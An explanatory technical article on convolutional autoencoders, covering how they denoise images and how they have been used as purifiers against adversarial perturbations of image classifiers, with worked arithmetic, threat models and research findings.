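# Convolutional autoencoders as image denoisers and as a defence against adversarial perturbations

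## What a convolutional autoencoder is, and three kinds of perturbation

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into an intermediate set of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the input from them. In a convolutional autoencoder, the input is usually an image, and the intermediate numbers form grids that record where certain local features occur in it.

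An autoencoder becomes useful when its output leaves out something in the input, such as noise. It learns to denoise when it is trained with noisy images as inputs and clean ones as targets. Since 2014 researchers have also placed autoencoders in front of image classifiers, the networks that assign an image to a class such as "truck" or "seven", hoping to remove small changes that an attacker has made to fool the classifier. An autoencoder used this way is called a purifier. Convolutional autoencoders remove random noise well, but they have performed much worse against deliberately chosen changes, and the results depend heavily on how they are tested.

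### One image through a small network

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) built a purifier for handwritten digits that is small enough to follow step by step. Its input is a 28 × 28 pixel greyscale image, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The first step is a convolution. A kernel, here a 3 × 3 grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position the layer multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the kernel has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a flat grey patch the products add up to 0. Over a patch that is black except for a white right-hand column they add up to 3, so this kernel responds to edges where dark changes to bright from left to right. Training sets the weights. The grid of responses is called a feature map, and three kernels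 produce three maps.

Pooling then shrinks each map by replacing every 2 × 2 block with its average. Two more convolutions follow, with kernels that span all three maps. Upsampling restores the original resolution by copying each value into a 2 × 2 block, and two final convolutions turn the maps back into a picture.

| Step | Array after the step | Numbers held |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 28 × 28 × 1 | 784 |
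| Convolution, 3 kernels | 28 × 28 × 3 | 2,352 |
| Average pooling | 14 × 14 × 3 | 588 |
| Convolution, 3 kernels | 14 × 14 × 3 | 588 |
| Convolution, 3 kernels | 14 × 14 × 3 | 588 |
| Upsampling | 28 × 28 × 3 | 2,352 |
| Convolution, 3 kernels | 28 × 28 × 3 | 2,352 |
| Convolution, 1 kernel | 28 × 28 × 1 | 784 |

Including one constant per kernel, the network has 310 adjustable numbers. Each output pixel depends only on one patch of the input, called its receptive field.

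The layer between encoder and decoder is called the bottleneck. Here it holds 588 numbers for an image of 784, so some information must be lost. This loss depends on the number of kernels as much as on the pooling. With eight kernels instead of three, the same 14 × 14 grid would hold 1,568 numbers, twice as many as the image, and the lower resolution would not force any loss. An autoencoder therefore doesn't necessarily compress its input. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs, Meng and Chen dropped pooling and used three convolutions in a row.

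A skip connection weakens the bottleneck further by carrying feature maps from an encoder layer straight to the decoder layer of the same resolution. In the digit network, one could join the 2,352 numbers from the first convolution to the upsampled maps, giving the decoder a 28 × 28 × 6 array. Fine detail then survives because it no longer has to pass through the 588-number bottleneck, but noise can bypass the bottleneck too. The best-known design of this type is the U-Net. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that Liao and colleagues chose it for a purifier in 2018.

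### Two training losses

Write f for the encoder, g for the decoder and x for a clean image. The plain reconstruction loss is the average, over the training images, of

‖x − g(f(x))‖²

that is, the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, summed over pixels. The denoising loss first makes a corrupted copy x̃ of each image and then averages

‖x − g(f(x̃))‖²

over images and over random corruptions. The target is the same clean image in both. Only the input differs.

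A network trained with the plain loss never receives a noisy image, so its training doesn't determine how it will handle one. If the bottleneck is wide enough, the best solution is to copy every pixel, including any noise. The denoising loss penalises copying. If the corruption is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, copying gives an average squared error of 0.01 per pixel, and the network can do better only by exploiting regularities in clean images. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) point out in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* that training this way removes the need for a narrow bottleneck.

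Their corruption was cruder than Gaussian noise. They set a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels to zero and trained the network to restore them. The loss works with any corruption, but the network is trained only on the kind chosen for it. Meng and Chen give the plain reconstruction loss for MagNet. They rely on the idea that natural images occupy a thin set within the space of all pixel arrays, called the data manifold, and that an autoencoder's output will lie close to it.

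### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation is the difference between a changed image and the original. Random noise changes each pixel independently, usually by an amount drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The grain in a dim photograph is close to this. Spatially structured noise has related values at nearby pixels, as in bands from a faulty sensor, blotches or textures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change designed to make a model err. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, distinguish noise from adversarial perturbations by the absence of malicious intent. Because an adversarial perturbation is defined by its purpose rather than its pattern, it may resemble either kind of noise.

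Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change over all pixels, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image changes by 0.1, the L-infinity size is 0.1 and the L2 size is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If a single pixel flips from black (0) to white (1), both sizes are 1. The second change is ten times larger in L-infinity but almost three times smaller in L2, so a claim of robustness means little without a stated norm.

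Papers on denoising more often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel. An error of 0.1 at every pixel gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 decibels. Halving the error to 0.05 raises the PSNR to about 26. Higher is better, but PSNR doesn't depend on which pixels are wrong or whether their values are too high or too low.

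### From a gradient to an attack

That omission matters, because direction is what an attacker chooses. Training a classifier relies on a loss J(θ, x, y), which is large when the classifier with weights θ gives a poor answer for image x with true label y. The training procedure computes how J changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can run the same calculation with respect to the pixels. The result, the gradient ∇ₓJ, holds one number per pixel: positive where brightening the pixel would raise the loss, negative where darkening it would. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

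x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, in whichever direction hurts the classifier. (Machado and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign. With the true label y that would lower the loss, so the plus sign is the right one.)

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear classifier to argue that a tiny ε can be enough. The classifier scores an image by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results. With 784 pixels, weights that all have magnitude 0.05, and ε = 0.1, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes all the contributions add, so the score shifts by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, so the expected shift is zero and the typical one is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The two perturbations have the same L2 and L-infinity sizes and the same PSNR of 20 decibels,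 but the first moves the score 28 times as far as the second typically does.

The factor of 28 is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the image. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi and colleagues proved that for affine classifiers (linear ones with an added constant), random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the classification, by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that square root is about 388. They also studied attackers who can optimise only within a randomly chosen subspace. If that subspace has one hundredth of the image's dimensions, a perturbation about ten times the size of the smallest adversarial one is enough to change the classification, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still do harm.

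The formula works on real networks even though they are not linear. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper one, a maxout network, to 89.4%. As a control, they trained a maxout network on images with random noise of plus or minus ε at each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial images, so training on random noise gave almost no protection against adversarial noise of the same size.

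Their explanation, which has held up less well than their method, assumes that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial neighbour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this with measurements showing that the two images lie in different linear regions, and that the network is markedly less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic of aligned and cancelling contributions is still a good way to understand why direction matters, but it does not fully explain deep networks.

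### Two senses of "structured"

Papers on this subject call perturbations "structured" in two senses. The first is that values at nearby pixels are correlated, which one can check from the perturbation alone. The second is that the perturbation lines up with directions a model is sensitive to, and checking this also requires the model.

A perturbation can fool a classifier without having correlated pixels, and vice versa. If the signs of a linear classifier's weights are haphazard, its worst perturbation, ε times those signs, looks like random noise, with no correlation between neighbouring pixels. Broad stripes are strongly correlated, but they barely change this classifier's output because their contributions nearly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues show a mild case of this in a real classifier that distinguishes threes from sevens. Its worst perturbation raises the error from 1.6% to 99%,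 although a person would not readily connect the pattern with either digit. Meng and Chen also remark that the adversarial perturbations in their examples "lack prominent patterns", but this is a judgement by eye and could have missed faint correlations.

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), Xie and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations for networks that label or locate objects, then randomly shuffled the rows or columns of each perturbation. Shuffling leaves every norm unchanged, but the shuffled perturbations caused only a negligible loss of accuracy. This rules out size as the explanation for the original perturbations' effect, and Xie and colleagues credit their spatial structure. But shuffling both breaks up correlations between neighbouring pixels and destroys the perturbation's alignment with the model, so the experiment can't show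 which of the two mattered.

### What the attacker knows

Testing a denoiser on random noise means averaging its results over many samples. Testing a defence means finding the worst perturbation within a size limit, and random sampling is a poor way to find it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Evaluators therefore need an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation, and they have to state how much that attacker knows.

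Call the classifier C and the purifier P. An unaware attacker computes the gradient for C alone, and the defender then runs the resulting image through P. A grey-box attacker knows the purifier's design and training data but not its weights, so they can train a similar purifier and hope that perturbations that defeat the copy also defeat the original. An adaptive attacker designs the attack against the combination C(P(x)). If the attacker knows all the weights, the attack is also white-box. The method hardly changes, because a convolutional autoencoder consists of differentiable steps and the gradient runs back through it as through a few extra layers of the classifier. Athalye and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), add the condition that the attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defender has fully specified the defence.

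Names for these attackers vary enough to cause mistakes. Carlini and Wagner call the unaware attacker "zero-knowledge" in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), while *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls it "oblivious". Meng and Chen call the same attack "blackbox", even though their attacker knows every weight of the classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge of the whole system. Machado and colleagues use "grey-box" for the unaware attacker, who has the classifier but no information about the defence.

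Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the unaware attacker and call resistance to one a bare minimum. They follow an old principle of cryptography that a defence should hold even when its design is public. If P removes a perturbation computed without reference to P, others of the same size may still succeed. A successful unaware attack is stronger evidence, because it shows that the defence fails even against an attacker who does not take it into account. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense* reports such a success for one type of perturbation.

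### Where the method came from

Denoising with autoencoders predates both its modern name and its use in security. Vincent and colleagues trace it to work in 1987 by LeCun and by Gallinari and colleagues, who proposed it as an alternative to Hopfield models, which are networks that recall stored patterns. In their own 2008 paper, Vincent and colleagues instead wanted to learn features that would give deep classifiers a good starting point, and they said they were not trying to build a competitive image denoiser. Their basic network was fully connected, with every pixel feeding every unit of the next layer. Masci, Meier and colleagues introduced convolution in *Stacked Convolutional Auto-Encoders for Hierarchical Feature Extraction* (2011), also to learn features.

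Gu and Rigazio (2014) introduced autoencoders as a defence in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They found that autoencoders removed much of the adversarial noise, but that new attacks could defeat the autoencoder and classifier together. The autoencoder they described in most detail was also fully connected, and its middle layer reduced 784 pixels to 128 numbers. Three years later, MagNet placed small convolutional autoencoders in front of the classifier instead.

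## How the network represents spatial features

Replacing full connections with convolutions builds locality and weight sharing into an autoencoder before training. Locality means each unit connects only to a small patch of the previous layer. Weight sharing means every position uses the same kernel, so a network that can detect a feature in one corner can detect it anywhere. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) derives much of the behaviour of convolutional denoisers from locality and from the equal treatment of positions that weight sharing brings. Training adds further features, which researchers have had to identify by looking inside trained networks.

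### Fewer weights

One kernel in the first layer of MagNet's digit network turns 784 pixels into 784 responses. Written as a matrix, that operation has 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries. Locality makes all but 6,724 of them zero, and weight sharing limits the rest to nine different values.

A fully connected autoencoder must learn every entry in its weight matrices separately. With a single hidden layer of 588 units, matching the digit network's bottleneck, it has 784 × 588 weights in each direction and 1,372 constants, or 923,356 adjustable numbers, compared with 310 in the convolutional network. The convolutional network's kernels also work on an image of any size, while the fully connected network needs new weights for a larger image.

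Convolutional networks can still be very large, because each kernel spans all the channels (feature maps) of the previous layer. In *Walking the Tightrope*, Manakov, Rohm and Tresp (2019) trained convolutional autoencoders with 50 to 90 million weights on images no larger than 128 × 128 pixels.

### How far one feature reaches

Stacking layers widens the receptive field. Let r be the width of the field in input pixels, and j the distance, also in input pixels, between neighbouring positions of the feature map. Both start at 1. A layer with kernel width k and stride s (the step by which the kernel moves) changes them as follows:

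r_new = r + (k − 1) × j

j_new = j × s

The kernel takes in k − 1 further positions, each j pixels from the last. Pooling follows the same rule. An encoder with two stages, each a 3 × 3 convolution followed by 2 × 2 pooling, gives:

| Layer | Kernel width k | Stride s | Field width r | Spacing j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixel | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
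| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

Each feature at the end of this encoder depends on a 10 × 10 patch, and neighbouring patches overlap by six pixels.

The decoder widens the receptive field further. Each output pixel of MagNet's digit network depends on a 16 × 16 patch of the input, about a third of the image. Without pooling, three successive 3 × 3 convolutions cover only 7 × 7 pixels. Within such a patch, the middle of a broad dark band can look exactly like the middle of a dark object, so the network cannot learn to distinguish them there.

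The recursion gives an upper limit, and a trained network may use less. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) examines the denoisers inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It compares their output with that of a simple local rule, which replaces each noisy patch with an average of clean training patches, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy one. At all but the highest noise levels, this rule predicted the networks' output better than the optimal denoiser for the training set did. The best-fitting patch size shrank as the noise decreased.

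### Shifted inputs

A network is translation equivariant if shifting the input shifts the feature maps by the same amount. In symbols, f(Sx) = S f(x), where f maps the input x to the feature maps and S is the shift. A convolution satisfies this for shifts of whole pixels because it applies the same kernel at every position. Applying a nonlinear function to each response separately preserves this property.

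The edges of the image can give the network information about position. Most networks pad the image with zeros so that the kernel can be centred on the outermost pixels, so a feature's surroundings change as it moves towards the edge. This effect reaches further inwards in deeper layers. In the digit network, more than four fifths of the output pixels have receptive fields that extend into the padding. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, point out that the deeper layers of a denoiser can therefore carry information about where a large feature lies, even after each map is averaged over all positions.

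Pooling and striding cause a different failure throughout the image. Averaging the row of pixels 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 0. If the bright bar moves one pixel to the right, the averages become 0, ½, ½, 0, which is not a shifted copy of the first result. If it moves two pixels, they become 0, 0, 1, 0, which is a shifted copy. Upsampling by copying then restores the first and third bars exactly but turns the second into a grey bar twice as wide. Later convolutions can sharpen the grey bar, but they start from a different signal. Each further halving of the resolution doubles the shift needed to get an exact copy, so an encoder that halves it three times is exactly equivariant only for shifts by multiples of eight pixels.

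For smaller shifts, the feature map should ideally move by a fraction of a position. This works only if the map is smooth enough for its samples to determine the values in between. Features that vary too fast for the grid appear as slower ones, an effect called aliasing. Both downsampling and nonlinear functions can cause it.

*Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) measures how closely shifting the bottleneck values matches shifting the decoded image in the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on compressed images. The test decodes a shifted set of bottleneck values, shifts the decoded original by the corresponding amount, and computes the PSNR between the two pictures. A version of the standard network retrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, reached 21.4 decibels, a typical discrepancy of almost 9% of the pixel range. Redesigning the resampling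 and nonlinear layers and adding a training penalty on shift errors raised this to 33.9 decibels, or about 2%. The PSNR for ordinary reconstruction fell slightly, from 26.5 to 25.5 decibels.

Redesigning the layers was not enough by itself. With random weights, the redesigned decoder scored 29.0 decibels, but training without the penalty lowered this to 24.6. The paper's explanation is that some aliasing survives the redesign and training amplifies it because it helps reconstruction. The paper describes a similar decline in the encoder, but the encoder figures it reports are 29.4 decibels before training and 29.5 after.

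Any small denoiser with pooling or stride also depends on alignment, because this dependence follows from the arithmetic of the layers. MagNet's digit network pools once, so its output for the same stroke can change after a one-pixel shift. It is less clear whether training makes this worse in such a small network, because the measurements come from a much larger one.

### Counting what the bottleneck holds

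The values in the bottleneck are often called the latent. If an encoder halves the height and width of an image with C colour channels n times and ends with c channels, the latent has c / (C × 4ⁿ) times as many values as the image. For a colour image (C = 3) and two halvings, the latent is smaller than the image only if c is below 48.

Practical networks vary in how large their innermost layer is relative to the image. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) describes a compact U-Net with two encoder levels and 66 channels throughout, so its innermost layer holds more numbers than the image. The largest latents of Manakov and colleagues are exactly the same size as the image, while Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses heavily.

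| Network | Numbers in the image | Numbers in the latent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion autoencoder | 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 | 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 | 0.02 |
| MagNet, digits | 28 × 28 × 1 = 784 | 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 | 0.75 |
| Manakov and colleagues, largest latent | 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 | 12 × 12 × 192 = 27,648 | 1 |
| *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* | 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 | 64 × 64 × 66 = 270,336 | 1.38 |

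The shape of the latent matters as well as its size. In a grid, the position of a number indicates where in the image the feature it records appears. Some autoencoders instead flatten the last grid into a list and pass it through a fully connected layer. Each entry of the resulting vector can depend on the whole image and need not correspond to any particular place, so moving an object may change every entry. This design also loses the saving in weights that convolution provides. Reducing the digit network's 588 numbers to a vector of 128 and expanding them again would add 151,244 adjustable numbers.

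*Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry* (2026) compares grid and vector latents of face images by measuring how quickly the values vary from one entry to the next. Slow variation dominates in grids, though not in quite the same way as in pixels. In a vector latent, the spectrum oscillates with no clear decline, as expected, because neighbouring entries in a vector need not be related.

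Manakov and colleagues tested the effect of the grid's shape by training autoencoders on cartoon figures, faces and varied photographs. They used three grid sizes and four total latent sizes, from 1/64 of the image's size up to its full size. For a 96 × 96 colour image, 432 numbers can form a 3 × 3 grid with 48 channels or a 12 × 12 grid with three. Larger grids clearly reduced the error on new images, while extra channels helped only slightly and not in every case. The researchers therefore recommend large grids for denoising, but they trained and tested only on clean images, and a latent that preserves fine detail might also preserve noise.

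### The linear case

If every layer is linear, mathematics gives a complete answer to what an autoencoder learns. Suppose the bottleneck holds p numbers and there are no restrictions on the weights. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the squared error has a unique minimum, at which the network projects each image onto the first p principal components of the data. These are the directions in pixel space along which the images vary most. With μ for the average image and u₁, u₂, … for the components, the output is

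g(f(x)) = μ + (u₁ · (x − μ)) u₁ + … + (uₚ · (x − μ)) uₚ

The remaining error is the variance along all the discarded components. Training cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum, because none exist. The weights are not unique, because the encoder can mix the p numbers in any reversible way as long as the decoder unmixes them.

For some images the components have a simple form. Call a collection of images stationary if the covariance between two pixels depends only on the displacement d from one to the other, so that it equals some function K(d) wherever the pair lies. Treat the image as wrapping round at its edges. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave e^(iωb), where b runs over pixel positions, then gives at position a

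Σ_b K(a − b) e^(iωb) = e^(iωa) × Σ_d K(d) e^(−iωd)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is a principal component. The constant is the power of the images at frequency ω. In natural photographs, power falls steeply as frequency rises, so the leading components are low-frequency waves. The best linear autoencoder for such images is therefore a low-pass filter, which keeps broad patterns and removes fine ones, whether they are noise or texture.

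Images of centred digits are not stationary, because the corners are always black. But a convolutional layer applies the same weights to patches from every position, so the relevant covariance is that of patches pooled over the whole image. Guo (2026), in *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders*, works out the linear case for an encoder that cuts the image into separate square blocks and applies one shared matrix to all of them. The best such encoder projects each block onto the leading principal components of the pooled blocks.

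The bottleneck in MagNet's autoencoder for digits has three numbers for every 2 × 2 block of pixels, so it need not remove much. A linear version keeps three of the block's four components. For typical images, it keeps the average, the left-right difference and the top-bottom difference, and loses the difference between the two diagonals, which is a tiny checkerboard pattern.

Guo also calculated how many numbers the linear solution needs to bring the squared error below 1% of the images' variance. Handwritten digits required 608 numbers, in a 4 × 4 grid with 38 channels, and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs required 512. Principal components of the whole image would need only 330 and 431 respectively, because they don't have to repeat the same local code at every position.

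Nonlinear networks hardly improved on the linear counts at that accuracy. In 10 of 13 datasets, trained nonlinear block autoencoders needed exactly the predicted number of channels, and in the other three the number differed by one. The set-up favoured agreement, since training started at the linear solution and lasted only 160 steps. Nonlinear networks can exploit more structure when some loss of detail is acceptable. At 10% error, a deeper network that also passed information between blocks needed a median of just 43% of the linear channel count.

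Guo proves that in the linear case, if smaller blocks fit evenly into larger ones, moving to the larger blocks, and hence to a coarser grid, never increases the total count needed for a given error. Manakov and colleagues, however, found that coarse grids did worse. The two results can be reconciled because the theorem concerns the best possible encoder, while the experiment tested the one that training found. Coarser grids need larger transforms with more weights to learn, and the disadvantage Manakov and colleagues observed was greatest when training data were scarce.

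### Learned filters

Masci and colleagues examined the kernels after training with the plain reconstruction loss. They found that max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block, was essential for learning what they called biologically plausible features, such as oriented edges, to which cells in the visual cortex also respond.

The likely reason is that without max-pooling, the network can too easily copy its input, since a kernel with a 1 at its centre and 0s elsewhere passes the image on unchanged. Max-pooling deletes most of the responses, so the decoder has to rebuild each patch from a few numbers. Kernels shaped like patterns that recur in images do this better than a kernel that only copies.

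Some denoising networks use fixed filters in the first layer instead of learning them. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* uses 22 fixed Gabor filters per colour channel. A Gabor filter is a short stretch of a wave that fades out at its ends, and it responds to stripes or edges of one orientation and width. The rationale is that such filters suit images in general, so the network needn't spend capacity on learning them.

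Deeper layers are harder to read off from their weights, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied their responses instead. They trained a U-Net to remove Gaussian noise from ImageNet photographs and averaged each channel over all positions. To see how many of the d channels in a layer were active at once, they used the participation ratio

(a₁ + … + a_d)² / (d × (a₁² + … + a_d²))

where aᵢ is the average of channel i. It is 1 if all the channels are equally active and 1/d if only one is. The ratio rose in the encoder and fell in the middle block and the decoder. They conclude that the encoder spreads signal and noise over many channels, and that the later blocks suppress those carrying mostly noise. Classical methods such as the Wiener filter also transform the image so that signal and noise separate, although with fixed transforms.

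The 512 channels of the middle block divided roughly into two groups. Many responded to most photographs. Others responded to only a small fraction, and the pictures that activated them most showed features such as dog faces or rectangular lattices. The overall pattern of activity stayed much the same as the noise level changed. These findings depend on a large network and a varied training set. A denoiser with three kernels per layer has too few channels to dedicate one to dog faces, although a network of any size can separate signal from noise by suppressing some responses.

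### Whether a wide network copies its input

Manakov and colleagues found that even their autoencoders with full-size latents did not learn to copy their input. After 1,000 passes through the training images, the error on new images was still well above zero. For the faces and photographs, a simple linear classifier also did better on the latents than on the raw pixels, which suggests that the latents were not just rearranged pixels. The researchers did not establish what prevented copying.

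Instance normalisation may partly explain why the network did not learn to copy its input. This layer follows every convolution and rescales each feature map to a standard mean and spread. An image and a brighter, higher-contrast version of it then produce nearly identical features, differing only near the borders, so the decoder cannot recover the original brightness and contrast. The result therefore doesn't show that autoencoders without this layer avoid copying.

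Skip connections make it easy for a network to copy its input, as Guo showed by training U-Nets with the innermost layer fixed at zero. On 11 datasets, the median reconstruction error was 0.07% of the images' variance. The skip connections carried 30 to 81 times as many numbers as the bottleneck would have needed for a 1% error. Whether such a network removes noise therefore depends on its training loss.

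### Artefacts from upsampling

A decoder can also add patterns that were not in the image. Many decoders enlarge their feature maps by transposed convolution, in which each value in the small map adds a weighted copy of the kernel to the larger one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) showed that these copies overlap unevenly whenever the stride doesn't divide the kernel width. With width 3 and stride 2, output pixels along a line alternately receive one contribution and two. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others, which produces a checkerboard pattern.

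Suitable weights could balance the contributions, but training rarely balances them completely. Odena and colleagues found the checkerboard pattern in networks with random weights, before any training, which suggests that the operation itself causes it. Kernels of width 4 overlap evenly at stride 2, yet networks can still learn weights that produce the pattern. They recommend enlarging the map by copying values and then applying an ordinary convolution, as MagNet's digit network does.

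The same pattern can appear in gradients. Computing the gradient of a strided convolution involves a transposed convolution, so some pixels receive much larger gradients than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the image. Odena and colleagues suggested that this might make adversarial perturbations more effective, but did not test it. The pattern would affect an attacker who computes gradients through a purifier with a strided encoder.

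### Memorised training images

An autoencoder with enough weights and few enough training images may reproduce those images whatever the input. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, trained a U-Net on a single CIFAR-10 image and then fed it white squares, Gaussian noise and other photographs. The output was close to the training image each time. A convolutional autoencoder trained on ten images mapped arbitrary inputs to one of the ten in a single pass. Another, trained on 100 images, produced one of its training images after they repeatedly fed its output back in.

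In their terms, the training images are attractors, meaning that the network moves nearby inputs closer to them. They prove that a sufficiently wide fully connected network can have an arbitrarily small average reconstruction error on new images even when every training image is an attractor.

Convolutional networks need depth to memorise images because each layer has a small receptive field. To output a stored image regardless of the input, a linear network must let every output pixel depend on every input pixel. Each 3 × 3 layer extends the receptive field by one pixel in every direction, and opposite edges of an s × s image are s − 1 pixels apart. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that at least s − 1 such layers are necessary, however many kernels each one has. For CIFAR-10, that means 31 layers. Downsampling increases the area of the image that each later layer covers, and in their experiments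 networks that downsampled memorised with far fewer layers.

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, describe the effect as a mechanism for storing and retrieving data, similar to the Hopfield models that early denoising autoencoders were meant to replace. The effect is less of a concern for small purifiers. The digit network has 310 weights, fewer than the number of pixels in one digit image, and defenders usually train on tens of thousands of images. A large U-Net trained on a small dataset, such as a collection of medical scans, is closer to the conditions of these experiments.

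### What an untrained network prefers

Convolutional architecture favours natural images even without training data. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, took a network with random weights, gave it a fixed random input, and adjusted the weights until its output resembled a single noisy image y. Writing G for the network and z for the random input, the procedure lowers

‖G(z) − y‖²

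by gradient descent. Given enough steps, a large network reproduces y with all its noise. Before that it passes through a stage in which the image has appeared but most of the noise has not, and stopping there gives a denoised picture.

*Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) found that a network large enough to fit anything needed many more steps to fit pure noise than to fit a natural image. It also proved, for a simple convolutional generator, that stopping early denoises images with the smooth structure typical of photographs. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, traced the effect to the network fitting low frequencies first, which makes early stopping act as a low-pass filter.

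The result is sensitive to when training stops. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) shows that ordinary gradient descent eventually fits the noise as well as the image. Adding random noise to the weight updates, a technique for averaging over many plausible networks, made the error level off at roughly the noise level of the image.

A trained denoiser shares the kind of architecture that makes smooth patterns easy to produce, but it doesn't fit a new image step by step, so it has no equivalent of the stopping point when it runs. The architecture helps against random noise, much of whose power lies at high frequencies. It doesn't help against broad bands and blotches because they vary slowly, like the smooth parts of the image, and are also easy for the network to produce.

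### Frequencies inside the latent

Researchers have closely studied the autoencoders in modern image generators since 2025, because generators work better on some latents than on others. Each channel of a grid latent is a small image, so its spatial frequencies can be measured like those of any other image. Skorokhodov, Girish and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders*, measured them for a family of autoencoders based on the Flux image generator. The latents contained much more high-frequency variation than the photographs did, and the excess grew with the number of channels.

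Deleting these fast variations, or high frequencies, from the latent quickly spoiled the reconstruction, whereas deleting high frequencies from a photograph barely changed it. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) reports the same for an autoencoder with 128 channels. The low frequencies of its latent alone gave a blurred picture with only colours and layout, and the high frequencies supplied details and recognisable content.

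Latents with few channels look more like images. According to *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), power in the four-channel latents of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, falls with frequency roughly as ω^(−1.29), slightly more slowly than in photographs. The linear case suggests why channel count matters. The first principal component of a block is roughly its average brightness, which changes slowly from block to block. Later components describe fine detail, which may be quite different in the next block, so each added channel tends to vary faster across the grid.

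This also applies to small denoisers that pool and then use several channels per position. A high frequency in the latent is not the same as a high frequency in the image, so smoothing the bottleneck would remove detail along with noise. *Spectrum Matching* (2026) reports that overly smooth latents also cause problems for generators. In denoisers without pooling, the latent grid has the same resolution as the image, so the argument for a mismatch between latent and image frequencies no longer applies.

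Two other findings have little bearing on purifiers. Skorokhodov and colleagues observed that a common regularisation of generator latents, which pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution and adds noise to them during training, increases their high frequencies. Plain denoising autoencoders don't use this regularisation. *SPAE* (2026) reports that in high-dimensional latent spaces, generated latents have less power at middle and high frequencies than those the encoder computes from real images. A purifier's decoder receives only latents from its own encoder, though an adversarial perturbation can still push them away from the latents it was trained on.

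## What the mathematics of denoising says can be removed

A denoiser's architecture limits what it can compute, and the training loss determines what it learns within those limits. For squared error, the ideal output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. We can therefore work out which perturbations a good denoiser removes and which it leaves in.

A noisy image is y = x + n, where x is the clean image and n is the noise. The denoiser's output is D(y).

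### Squared error and the conditional mean

Many clean images could lie behind a given y, some more probable than others. Let m = E[x | y] be their average, weighted by those probabilities. If the denoiser outputs an image a, its expected squared error is

E[‖x − a‖² | y] = E[‖x − m‖² | y] + ‖m − a‖²

The cross term vanishes because x − m averages to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on a, so the error is smallest when a = m. This holds for every y, so the best possible denoiser is the conditional mean:

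D(y) = E[x | y]

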